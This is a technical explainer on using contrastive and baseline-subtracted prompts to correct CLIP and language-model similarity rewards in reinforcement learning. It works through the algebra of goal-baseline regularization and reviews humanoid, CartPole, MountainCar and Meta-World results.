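# Contrastive and baseline-subtracted prompts for language and vision-language rewards

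## Similarity rewards and why they favour typical, vivid scenes

Contrastive and baseline-subtracted prompts correct a reward that a pretrained model computes from a written goal. A person describes the outcome an agent should reach, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a language model or a vision-language model (VLM, a model that relates images to text) scores how well each situation matches the description. This score replaces a hand-written reward, but it also rises for scenes that are merely common, striking or easy to caption. The corrections add a second description, neutral or opposite to the goal, and subtract its score or use it to remove part of the model's representation of the scene.

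These rewards are usually used in reinforcement learning, where an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ per step. Designers must express everything they want through the reward. In a video game, they can use the score. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of building a house, where even in a simulator it is hard to write code that determines from the state variables whether the agent has succeeded. An agent with many goals needs such code for each of them, so a model that accepts goals in plain English is appealing.

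### Two kinds of score

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map their inputs to vectors in a single space. Such a vector is the input's embedding. The training data are images with their captions, and training pulls the embedding of each image toward that of its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. Take the embedding s of an image of the current state and the embedding g of the goal prompt, scale both to length 1, and their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them:

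R(state) = s·g

This is the plain similarity reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used it to train a simulated humanoid in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) still give it as the usual definition in *DriveVLM-RL*, before building a more elaborate reward for driving.

The other kind of score comes from a language model, which assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. The score of a text x in a context c is the sum of the logarithms:

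log p(x | c) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The text can describe an outcome or give a verdict. In *TOPReward* (2026), a method for robot videos, a VLM receives the instruction and the video so far, and the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer "True". Log-probabilities are never above zero, whereas cosine similarities can be positive, and this difference matters when episodes can end early.

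### One training step

In the humanoid experiments of Rocamonde and colleagues, the program embeds the goal prompt once, at the start. The agent then acts in a physics simulator under its current policy, and the program stores each transition (state, action, next state) in a buffer without a reward. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the program renders the states as images and embeds them with CLIP's image encoder. The reward for each transition is the dot product of its image embedding and the goal embedding. The program moves the rewarded transitions to a second buffer, and a standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) samples from it to update the policy before the agent acts again. A run took 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, and CLIP's weights stayed fixed.

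In this loop, the policy shifts toward whatever raises s·g, which can be bent knees or a pose that looks more like the robots in captioned pictures. Nothing checks whether the robot kneels. Often, raising s·g also brings the robot close enough to kneeling. With the largest public CLIP model and the plain reward, for example, the agent did learn to kneel. Problems start when a pose raises s·g without bringing the robot closer to kneeling.

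### Where the typicality preference comes from

Text is a poor record of how often things happen. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times. Per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as aeroplanes, yet plane crashes appeared in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias, and they attribute it to writers leaving out what readers already know and dwelling on what readers will find interesting.

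Language models inherit the gap, at least in part. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared three models' scores with published US statistics on how often events, from blinking to being murdered, occur in a person's lifetime. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The divergence was 2.94 for raw phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as eating, and worse on rare and dramatic ones, such as dying. BERT's top completion for "The person is" was "killed". The comparison is rough, since the phrase counts do not come from the corpora that trained these models, but it suggests that training can amplify the bias as well as copy it.

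Those models are small by present standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) queried much larger ones, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects. The results suggested that very large models overcome some forms of reporting bias, namely those that arise from which words appear next to each other. Colour is a simple case, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) offers a reason why the problem might last longer for events. Impossible events hardly occur in text, so models rightly score them low, but writers over-report unlikely events and under-report likely ones, which makes those two harder to tell apart.

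Log-probability scores have a further preference that a more faithful corpus would not remove. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ]

where c could be the goal. The first term is the probability of the text with no goal in view, and a stock phrase does well there whatever the goal. Only the second term measures the fit between text and goal. Something similar turns up when a model hands out verdicts on whole texts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that the apparent preference of model judges for their own writing is really a preference for text that is easy for the judge to predict, whoever wrote it.

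Captions rarely mention spatial relations or what is absent from a picture. People write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog", and almost nobody notes that a picture contains no parrots. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images used to train the OpenCLIP models. They estimate that 0.1% of its captions state a spatial relation visible in the image and another 0.1% contain a real negation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". When OpenCLIP models had to pick the right caption out of four, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 26 to 31% on spatial relations and 11 to 13% on negation. Larger models and more data of the same kind barely helped.

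The omission is a habit that instructions can change. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked annotators for negations and before-and-after relations, the share of captions with a negation rose from 2% to 52%, and the share with a temporal relation from 2% to 44%, on the same 100 images. Some newer generative models also do far better (OpenAI's o1 reached 97.6% on spatial relations, though only 64.7% on negation), but most of the rewards discussed here use CLIP. If a goal depends on a detail that captions rarely record, the score presumably reflects mostly the rest of the picture.

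The wording of the prompt also matters, apparently for the same reason. Baumli and colleagues trained agents to open apps on an Android phone and found that "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" gave a better reward than "Open [TASK]". They guess that this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe situations more often than they give commands.

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of this preference in image-text models. It uses pairs of generated images for prompts that name only a broad category, such as an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. One image fits the prompt but shows an unusual member of the category, a cockroach with one branch. The other shows a familiar member, a cat, but gets the branch wrong. A scorer passes a pair if it ranks the correct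 image higher. The table gives the share of pairs passed on a test subset of 900, which human annotators also judged. CLIPScore is essentially the same cosine similarity as the plain reward.

| Scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| CLIPScore | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

A scorer that could not count branches and had no preference for cats would score near 0.5, so missing the detail cannot by itself explain CLIPScore's pass rate of 0.25. CLIPScore also favours the familiar image. Picture quality is unlikely to explain the result, because two automatic quality measures rated both sets of images almost the same. GPT-5 scores close to chance. It may often miss the detail, or its ability to spot the detail and its preference for the prototype may roughly cancel out; the pass rates alone cannot separate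 these explanations. The images are also synthetic stills with one planted error, which makes them quite different from frames of a simulated robot. These results do not show how large the effect is during training.

The text and image results agree if "typical" means typical of descriptions. A model learns what people often describe, which may be the ordinary form of a thing or an extraordinary event. Murder is rare but over-reported in web text, while the cat that CLIP favours is common. The typicality preference is the tendency of a model's score to rise for common, vivid or easily captioned outcomes, whether or not they meet the goal.

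### Subtracting a second description

Rocamonde and colleagues pair the goal prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" with a baseline prompt, "a humanoid robot", which describes the setting and leaves out the goal. Much of what makes an image match the longer prompt makes it match the shorter one as well. With b for the embedding of the baseline prompt, the plain reward splits into two parts:

s·g = s·b + s·(g − b)

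The first part pays for looking like a humanoid robot. The second pays for the difference that "kneeling" makes. Removing the first part leaves the score difference, s·g − s·b, the simplest of the corrections. (Rocamonde and colleagues do not subtract. Their goal-baseline regularization pulls the state embedding toward the line through b and g before scoring it.)

Subtracting a baseline score can reverse which image gets the higher reward. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot standing in a clean, photogenic pose scores 0.29 on the goal prompt and a robot kneeling awkwardly scores 0.28. The plain reward is higher for the standing robot. If their baseline scores are 0.27 and 0.23, the differences are 0.02 and 0.05, so the kneeling robot now gets the higher reward.

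The correction worked here because the two baseline scores differed. Had both been 0.25, the differences would have been 0.04 and 0.03, with the standing robot still in front by the same 0.01. This holds in general for episodes of fixed length. Subtract a constant k from the reward at each of T steps, and the return of every trajectory falls by the same amount,

k(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

so every policy's expected return falls by that amount too and their order stays as it was. The measure by which Rocamonde and colleagues compare reward functions reflects this: a constant offset drops out of it. The same goes for ranking texts, where a baseline score that is equal for all candidates cannot reorder them. So a baseline helps only if its score varies with the thing being ranked. If every state the robot could reach looked equally like "a humanoid robot", subtracting s·b would achieve nothing,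 however well someone had chosen the words. (The rule is about which policy is best. A shift in the reward can still affect how quickly a particular algorithm finds it.)

The rule fails when the agent's behaviour can end the episode, because the agent then controls how many times it collects the constant. CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, normally ends the episode when the pole drops. Rocamonde and colleagues note in an appendix that any positive reward function then leads the agent to solve the task. Even a reward of 1 per step that ignores the image would work, because the agent can collect more only by keeping the pole up. Success would therefore not be evidence that CLIP had recognized an upright pole. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the termination and ran every episode for 200 steps.

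If the episode still ends when the pole falls, subtracting a constant from the reward can reverse what the agent learns. Suppose the plain reward is about 0.25 at every step. Without discounting, balancing for 200 steps returns 50, and dropping the pole after 10 steps returns 2.5. Subtracting 0.3 from each reward changes these returns to −10 and −0.5, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible. A raw log-probability given as the reward at every step creates the same incentive without any subtraction, because it is never positive.

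In the set-up of Baumli and colleagues, the VLM reward is either 0 or 1, and the episode ends early only on success, when the reward reaches 1. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step would give the agent a reason to delay success until just before time runs out. Replacing plain similarity with the score difference raises the same issue, because the difference can be positive or negative where the similarity was positive. In an environment where episodes can end early, this replacement changes how much the agent gains by staying in the episode, separately from any effect on how typical scenes are rewarded.

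## Goal-baseline regularization: the formula and what it does

Goal-baseline regularization uses the same two prompts as the score difference, but it moves the state embedding s toward the line through b and g and then measures how far the result lies from g. Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward as

R(state) = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

where proj(s) is the point on the line closest to s, the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and α is the regularization strength, from 0 to 1.

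The reasoning is that the direction from b to g captures the change from the environment's default state to the desired one, so anything in the image embedding off that direction is probably irrelevant to the task. In *VLM-RM*, a blog post accompanying the paper, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) give a more practical aim, to make the reward smoother and easier to learn from. Neither aim is quite the same as removing the typicality preference, and it takes some algebra to see how far the formula does that.

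### From two prompts to a reward

The calculation adds very little to the training loop described earlier. It goes like this:

1. Before training, the program also embeds the baseline prompt and scales the vector to length 1, which fixes the line through b and g for the whole run.
2. For each state, it drops a perpendicular from s onto the line. The foot of the perpendicular is proj(s).
3. It mixes the two points. At α = 0.5 the result is halfway between s and proj(s).
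4. It takes the squared distance from the mixture to g, halves it, and subtracts it from 1.

Since s and g have length 1, ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g, so 1 − ½‖s − g‖² = s·g. The formula therefore gives the plain similarity reward when α = 0. When α = 1, the reward depends only on the position of proj(s) along the line, so two images with the same projection get the same reward, however else they differ.

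Rocamonde and colleagues tune α instead of fixing it at 1, because they cannot be sure that the direction from b to g captures everything relevant about the goal.

The definition does not make clear which line is meant. It describes the line as "spanned by" the two embeddings, but in linear algebra two vectors normally span a plane through the origin. According to the paper, full projection removes every component of s orthogonal to g − b. This rules out a plane but is consistent with both the line through the points b and g and the parallel line through the origin.

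Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, a method for training a simulated robot arm, build directly on this reward and write it out in matrix form. With d = g − b, in the notation used here,

R(state) = 1 − ½‖P(s − g)‖², where P = α·ddᵀ/‖d‖² + (1 − α)·I

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that points along d and multiplies the rest by 1 − α. Since P acts on s − g, the distance from the goal, this version agrees with the line through b and g. The choice is of some practical importance. At α = 0 and α = 1 both lines rank states identically, but in between, the line through the origin amounts to a weaker correction for the same α.

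### The prompt pairs

These are some of the pairs that Rocamonde and colleagues used:

| Task | Baseline prompt | Goal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | "pole and cart" | "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" |
| MountainCar | "a car in the mountain" | "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag" |
| Humanoid, kneeling | "a humanoid robot" | "a humanoid robot kneeling" |
| Humanoid, lotus position | "a humanoid robot" | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" |
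| Humanoid, splits | "a humanoid robot" | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" |
| Humanoid, arms crossed | "a humanoid robot" | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" |

(MountainCar is another standard exercise, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill.) All eight humanoid tasks share one baseline. These were the first prompts the researchers tried for each task, so nobody had tuned the pairs to suit the method.

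The two kneeling prompts differ by a single word, but the other pairs differ by more than the desired pose. The splits prompt also mentions gymnastics, and the lotus prompt mentions meditating. The baseline can only remove what it shares with the goal prompt, so whatever CLIP associates with those words is part of g − b, and no value of α removes it. A picture that looks like a gymnastics scene could presumably gain some reward even if nobody in it is stretching a leg.

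### A weighted average of two rewards

The steps from here on are not in the paper, but they follow from its definition by ordinary algebra. Write p for proj(s). The vector from g to s has two parts: p − g, which runs along the line, and s − p, which is perpendicular to it. Mixing s with p leaves the first part alone and shrinks the second:

α·p + (1 − α)·s − g = (p − g) + (1 − α)(s − p)

The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length as

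‖p − g‖² + (1 − α)²‖s − p‖²

The same theorem gives ‖s − p‖² = ‖s − g‖² − ‖p − g‖². Substituting that and putting the result back into the definition gives

R = (1 − α)²·(s·g) + [1 − (1 − α)²]·(1 − ½‖p − g‖²)

The regularized reward is a weighted average of the plain reward and the fully projected reward (α = 1). The weight on the plain reward is (1 − α)², not 1 − α, so intermediate values of α have a stronger effect than one might expect. The weight falls to about half at α = 0.29 and to a quarter at α = 0.5.

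It remains to express the projected reward in familiar terms. Let Δ be the score difference, s·g − s·b, and let D be the distance between the two prompts' embeddings, so that D² = ‖g − b‖² = 2 − 2 g·b. The component of s − g along the line is

(s − g)·(g − b)/D = (Δ − D²/2)/D

and therefore

projected reward = 1 − ½(D/2 − Δ/D)²

This expression depends on the image only through Δ, so at full strength, goal-baseline regularization is a nonlinear function of the score difference alone.

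Let t be the position of proj(s) on the line, with t = 0 at b and t = 1 at g. The same algebra gives t = ½ + Δ/D². An image that matches both prompts equally well projects to the midpoint. As Δ grows, the projection moves toward g and the projected reward rises, until the projection reaches g at Δ = D²/2. Beyond that, the projection overshoots g and the reward falls, even though the image matches the goal prompt increasingly well relative to the baseline.

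### How α sets the subtraction weight

Near the midpoint the curve is close to a straight line with slope ½. Replacing it by that line and dropping constants, the regularized reward becomes

½[1 + (1 − α)²]·(s·g) − ½[1 − (1 − α)²]·(s·b)

Dividing by the factor in front of s·g does not change which state scores higher. To first order, the method therefore ranks states by

s·g − λ s·b, with λ = [1 − (1 − α)²] / [1 + (1 − α)²]

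Here λ is the subtraction weight, which multiplies the baseline score before it is subtracted. It depends only on α, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The wording of the baseline prompt affects s·b but, to this order, not its weight.

This ties the method back to the split s·g = s·b + s·(g − b). Subtracting λ s·b leaves

Δ + (1 − λ) s·b

so at α = 0.5 the agent still collects 40% of the payment for looking like a humanoid robot in general. Only at α = 1 is the whole of it gone, and the ranking then follows the score difference, as long as no state overshoots. If s·b measured the typicality preference perfectly, anything short of full strength would leave some of that preference in place. It also measures other things, and full strength brings risks of its own.

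The projection is thus closer to subtraction than the geometry suggests. With α = 0.5, it ranks states in nearly the same order as s·g − 0.6 s·b. The projection also adds curvature, with diminishing returns as proj(s) approaches g and a penalty for going past it. This might help against an agent that searches for images with an absurdly high score difference, but it can also penalize ordinary good states, as the example below shows.

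Projecting the text instead of the image changes the subtraction weight that a given α produces. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another method for simulated robot arms, applies the matrix P to the embedding of a subtask description, with "robot arm" as the baseline text, and then takes a cosine. (It also projects the image embedding, along a direction that comes from two images.) In the text step alone, P turns g into (1 − α/2)g − (α/2)b, so scoring an image against the result ranks images by s·g − λ s·b, with λ = α/(2 − α). At α = 0.5, λ is a third rather than 0.6. The line through the origin gives the same weight to first order. Values of α from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers project the same thing in the same way.

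### Two states, worked through

In an invented example, the two prompts have g·b = 0.85. A vivid state that does not meet the goal scores 0.31 on the goal prompt and 0.30 on the baseline prompt. A less vivid state that does meet the goal scores 0.30 and 0.27.

Scores this close together are realistic for CLIP. *ReCAST* (2026), which trains image generators using CLIP similarity as one of its rewards, reports that the lowest score across all the trained checkpoints was 0.26. It explains that image and text embeddings occupy separate cones, so their cosines fall in a narrow positive band. Those scores compared generated images with their own prompts, and frames from a robot simulator may well score lower, but the example depends only on the band being narrow.

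The plain reward is higher for the vivid state by 0.01. The score differences are 0.01 for the vivid state and 0.03 for the goal state, which is the opposite order. Here D² = 2 − 1.70 = 0.30, so the projection of the vivid state lands at t = 0.5 + 0.01/0.30 ≈ 0.53 and that of the goal state at t = 0.6. Both are well short of g. The projected rewards come to 0.9673 and 0.9760, and the weighted average gives the rest:

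| α | λ | Vivid state | Goal state | Goal minus vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3100 | 0.3000 | −0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.5466 | 0.5434 | −0.0033 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.7307 | 0.7326 | +0.0019 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.8030 | 0.8070 | +0.0040 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.9608 | 0.9692 | +0.0085 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9673 | 0.9760 | +0.0087 |

The plain reward is 0.01 higher for the vivid state, and the projected reward is 0.0087 higher for the goal state. The ranking flips when these weighted differences cancel. At that point the weight on the plain reward, (1 − α)², has dropped to 0.0087/0.0187 ≈ 0.464, so α is about 0.32.

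The first-order rule puts the flip slightly earlier. Setting 0.31 − 0.30λ equal to 0.30 − 0.27λ gives λ = 1/3, which corresponds to α of about 0.29 instead of 0.32. The difference comes from the curve, whose slope at position t is 1 − t. The slope is ½ only at the midpoint, and both states lie a little beyond it, so a larger score difference adds slightly less reward than it would on a straight line.

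The vivid state's advantage came from directions other than the line through the two prompts. Its squared distance to g is 2 − 0.62 = 1.38, of which only 0.065 lies along the line. The goal state's squared distance is 1.40, with 0.048 along the line, so it is closer to g in the direction that separates the prompts but farther from it in the other directions combined. About 95% of the squared distance lies in those other directions. Much of that must be the general separation between images and texts, which is roughly the same for every frame and cannot affect the ranking. The rest can include the lighting, the background, how photogenic the pose is, and any feature of the goal that the two prompts fail to distinguish. The only effect of α is to shrink the distance in these other directions, all by the same factor.

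### When the two prompts are close

The first-order rule leaves out the distance between the prompts. If the four scores in the example stay the same but the prompts are more alike, with g·b = 0.97, then D² is 0.06 and the goal state's projection lands exactly on g. The goal state now overtakes the vivid state at α = 0.5 instead of 0.32. At g·b = 0.98, the projected reward peaks at Δ = 0.02. The vivid state (Δ = 0.01) and the goal state (Δ = 0.03) are equally far from that peak, so full projection (α = 1) gives them equal rewards. At every lower α, the vivid state has the higher reward. If the prompts were even closer, full projection would rank the goal state below the vivid state.

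Plain subtraction has no such limit, since the score difference is 0.03 against 0.01 for any value of g·b. A pair of prompts that differ by one word, like the kneeling pair, is attractive because the shared words cancel, but D is likely to be small for such a pair. Checking this before training takes little compute, because g·b needs only the two texts and D²/2 can be compared with the score differences of a few rendered frames.

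### The size of the reward

α affects the reward values as well as the order of states. In the table, the reward rises from about 0.3 to about 0.97 for both states as α increases. Like any constant offset, this is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but not when the agent's behaviour can end the episode. In that case, the regularized reward at high α adds nearly 1 for each extra step, almost regardless of what the image shows, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. The score difference stays near zero and gives the agent little reason to do this. The two corrections can therefore train different behaviour even when they rank frames the same way.

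Regularization also changes the spread of the rewards. Ateş and colleagues computed the reward at values of α from 0 to 1 for a robot arm that had to pick up a red cube. Their baseline prompt was "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table", and the goal prompt changed with each stage of the task. In the episode they plotted, a higher α stretched the reward over a wider range but hardly altered the shape of the curve over time. When they rescaled the curves to the same range, the curves nearly coincided. They chose α = 0.9 because larger differences from step to step give the learning algorithm a stronger signal.

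The formula does not guarantee a wider range. While one goal prompt is active, and to first order, moving from one state to another changes the plain reward by the change in s·g, and changes the fully projected reward by half the change in Δ. If s·g rises by 0.02 and s·b stays put, full projection halves the gain to 0.01. For projection to widen the gap, s·b has to fall by more than s·g rises. That is plausible in this task, because a gripper that lifts the cube makes the picture a worse match for a cube on a table. (States whose projections lie near b, where the curve is steeper, would also show a larger gain.)

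The rescaled curves may also nearly coincide because the goal score and the baseline score moved in opposite directions in a fairly fixed proportion. The plain reward and the score difference would then put the frames in almost the same order, and α would have little to correct. In the invented example, vividness raises both scores together, and α changes which state gets the higher reward. A designer could tell these cases apart by plotting s·g against s·b over a sample of frames. α mainly sets the scale if the points fall on a straight downward line, but it also changes the ranking if they scatter. The new ranking would still need to be compared with what people would judge to be success.

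## What goal-baseline regularization achieved in tests

Rocamonde and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on two standard control exercises and on the simulated humanoid. Regularization improved the CLIP reward on some measures, but there is little evidence that it produced better agents. In the most direct later test, full projection (α = 1) did worse on average than no regularization.

### CartPole and MountainCar

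Both tasks have a known goal, so Rocamonde and colleagues could plot the CLIP reward against a single measure of progress. In CartPole, this was the angle of the pole. At every α they plotted, the reward was highest when the pole was upright, and regularization had little effect on the curve.

In MountainCar, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the car's horizontal position. With the environment's standard, very abstract graphics, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, so an agent might struggle to learn from it. They then drew the same scene with a realistic mountain and car. The reward became well shaped when they combined these textures with regularization, and at higher α its curve resembled the hill itself. This shape suits the task because the car's engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal. The car first has to back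 up the opposite slope to gain momentum, and a reward that follows the hill presumably encourages that too.

The training results are weaker evidence about regularization than the plots. After 3 million steps, agents succeeded every time in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar for most values of α. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent in the untextured MountainCar. Success in MountainCar therefore depended on the textures, and the exact value of α mostly did not matter.

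The humanoid's success also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the agent knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP gives better rewards for images that look more like its training data. A baseline prompt cannot produce that kind of improvement because it only changes how the program scores an embedding CLIP has already computed.

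### The humanoid results used no regularization

The paper's main result is that the humanoid learned five of eight tasks from a single sentence each. It had a 100% success rate at kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. The rate was 64% for standing with hands on hips, and 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms. All of these runs used the plain similarity reward (α = 0).

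The success rates come from a fairly simple procedure. For each task, Rocamonde and colleagues took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward across four random seeds and recorded 100 episodes. One of the authors watched them and sorted each into one of five bins, according to whether the robot held the correct pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. An episode was a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. (The caption in the appendix counts only values above 50 steps, which leaves the status of the middle bin unclear.)

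A rate of 100% therefore applies to the best of four runs and does not measure how reliably training works. Rocamonde and colleagues did at least choose the policy by its CLIP reward rather than by the human verdict. They acknowledge that their procedure is basic and might be biased, and they published videos of the agents so that others could judge.

### EPIC distance

Training an agent for every value of α and then watching its videos takes a lot of time and compute. To reduce this, Rocamonde and colleagues compared rewards using the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021. It compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either.

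The calculation first adjusts both rewards to remove differences that cannot change which policy is best. For a reward that depends only on the state the agent reaches, this amounts to subtracting the average reward. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some chosen set of states:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed. The reward's overall scale does not affect the distance, which is useful here because changing α also changes the scale.

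For the humanoid, the second reward function is a set of human labels: 1 for an image of the robot kneeling and 0 for any other image. If p is the share of kneeling images and σ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all the images, the correlation becomes

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (mean reward of kneeling images − mean reward of the others) / σ

In an invented example, suppose half the images show kneeling and have an average reward of 0.28, the others average 0.26, and σ is 0.02. Then ρ and the distance are both 0.5. Suppose a correction then halves the variance within each group, perhaps by removing the effect of lighting, without changing either average. σ falls to about 0.016, ρ rises to 0.63 and the distance drops to 0.43. The reward separates the two groups more cleanly, although the gap between their averages is the same.

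This is a reasonable test of whether regularization removes irrelevant variation, but a weaker test of what an agent will learn. Rocamonde and colleagues seem to overstate the importance of the correlation when they write in their appendix that, for a task of this kind, the quality of the best policy depends entirely on it. A strange pose that is not kneeling could have the highest CLIP reward of all. If that pose is rare among the labelled images, it would hardly affect the correlation, but the best policy for that reward would be to reach the pose and hold it.

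The choice of images matters for the same reason. Rocamonde and colleagues collected them from every saved stage of the training run in which the largest CLIP model gave the highest reward, and one author labelled them. Training with another α could lead the agent to poses missing from these images, and the distance would not reflect those poses.

### Kneeling

Rocamonde and colleagues measured how far the reward was from the human labels for four CLIP models of different sizes and several values of α. Regularization brought the reward closer to the labels for all four models and helped the small ones most. They describe the method as fairly robust to the choice of α, with most intermediate values better than either 0 or 1.

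This is the best evidence for the method, but it does not establish that the correction removed the typicality preference. Anything that varies from image to image without affecting whether the robot is kneeling adds to σ. A preference for familiar poses would do so, but so would noise in a small model's embeddings. Noise could also explain why small models gained more, since there would be more of it to remove.

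It is also unclear whether the improvement was large enough to matter for training. Without regularization, the distance fell smoothly as the models grew. The success of the agents did not follow the same smooth path:

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Kneeling success rate |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

These rates come from two seeds per model. ViT-H-14 gave a better reward than the two smaller models but still failed completely. So a lower distance can have no visible effect until the reward passes some threshold, and Rocamonde and colleagues found that threshold hard to predict.

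Rocamonde and colleagues do not report training agents with ViT-H-14 at several values of α, which would test whether regularization carries that model past the threshold. With the largest model, the plain reward already led to success in every episode, so regularization could not improve the success rate. They suggest that a finer measure of success might be needed to detect a benefit.

### The three failed tasks

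In an appendix, Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents on three tasks that the humanoid had failed to learn, which left more room for improvement: crossing its arms, putting its hands on its hips and standing on one leg. They set α to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

Regularization did not help. The agents did about as well at α = 0.2 as at α = 0, and larger values made them worse.

Rocamonde and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Regularization may help small CLIP models more than large ones, which would fit the kneeling result, or it may improve the reward too little to change the agents noticeably. Either could account for the lack of a gain, but neither explains why performance would fall at α = 0.4 and 0.6. Projection may have caused the drop by removing information about the pose along with the irrelevant parts of the embedding. Alternatively, the learning algorithm may have been less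 suited to the rescaled reward, since all the humanoid runs used the same training settings, which the researchers had tuned on kneeling.

The one-leg task may not be a fair test, because Rocamonde and colleagues suspect the simulated robot's round feet prevent it from balancing on one leg. The two arm tasks are more informative. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers believe CLIP cannot reliably tell the difference.

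The choice of baseline may have contributed here. The goal prompt for crossed arms also mentions standing up, which the baseline leaves out, so a robot can still earn part of the reward just by standing, even at α = 1. A baseline such as "a humanoid robot standing up" would cancel more of that reward. The robot might still have failed the task, because if CLIP cannot detect whether the arms are crossed, removing the reward for standing leaves little for the robot to learn from. The experiment did not compare a second baseline, so it cannot show whether the problem was the baseline or CLIP.

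The evidence is also limited because a single author judged the episodes, and the comparisons between values of α rely on histograms of those judgements. Rocamonde and colleagues say the cost of human evaluation ruled out a more thorough study.

### A later test of α = 0 against α = 1

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two extreme values on five tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five seeds each. It included the CLIP reward as a competitor to its own method, which trains a model to choose the better of two videos. The agents learned from recorded data instead of exploring.

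Liu and colleagues used the CLIP reward in two ways. In one set of runs, they trained the agent on it directly. In the other, they used it only to choose the better of two recorded segments, then trained a second model on those choices to produce a new reward. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Task | Direct reward, α = 0 | Direct reward, α = 1 | Choices, α = 0 | Choices, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
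| Button press | 60.3 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 44.2 |
| Door close | 45.8 | 41.1 | 57.6 | 45.7 |
| Drawer close | 69.4 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 49.2 |
| Faucet close | 60.1 | 33.7 | 57.3 | 51.3 |
| Window open | 23.9 | 23.7 | 33.2 | 20.7 |
| Average | 51.9 | 47.3 | 56.7 | 42.2 |

When the agent learned from the reward directly, the whole deficit at full projection (α = 1) came from the faucet-closing task. On the other four tasks, full projection was slightly ahead on average. The faucet result also had a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, so this half of the table is weak evidence against regularization.

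When the reward was used only to choose between segments, full projection (α = 1) did worse than no projection (α = 0) on all five tasks, by between 6 and 29 points. The size of the reward should not matter here, because the choice depends only on which segment scores higher, so full projection seems to have put the segments in a worse order. The comparison also includes a reward labelled CLIP, which should be nearly the same as α = 0 and averaged 53.6. The difference between those two averages gives a rough idea of how much similar rewards can differ by chance or through small details of the set-up, and the gap between α = 0 and α = 1 is several times larger.

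Liu and colleagues also correlated each reward with Meta-World's built-in reward. The average correlation was −0.005 for the plain reward (α = 0) and −0.171 at α = 1. The plain reward therefore had almost no consistent relation to progress in these tasks, so a baseline prompt probably had little useful signal to recover.

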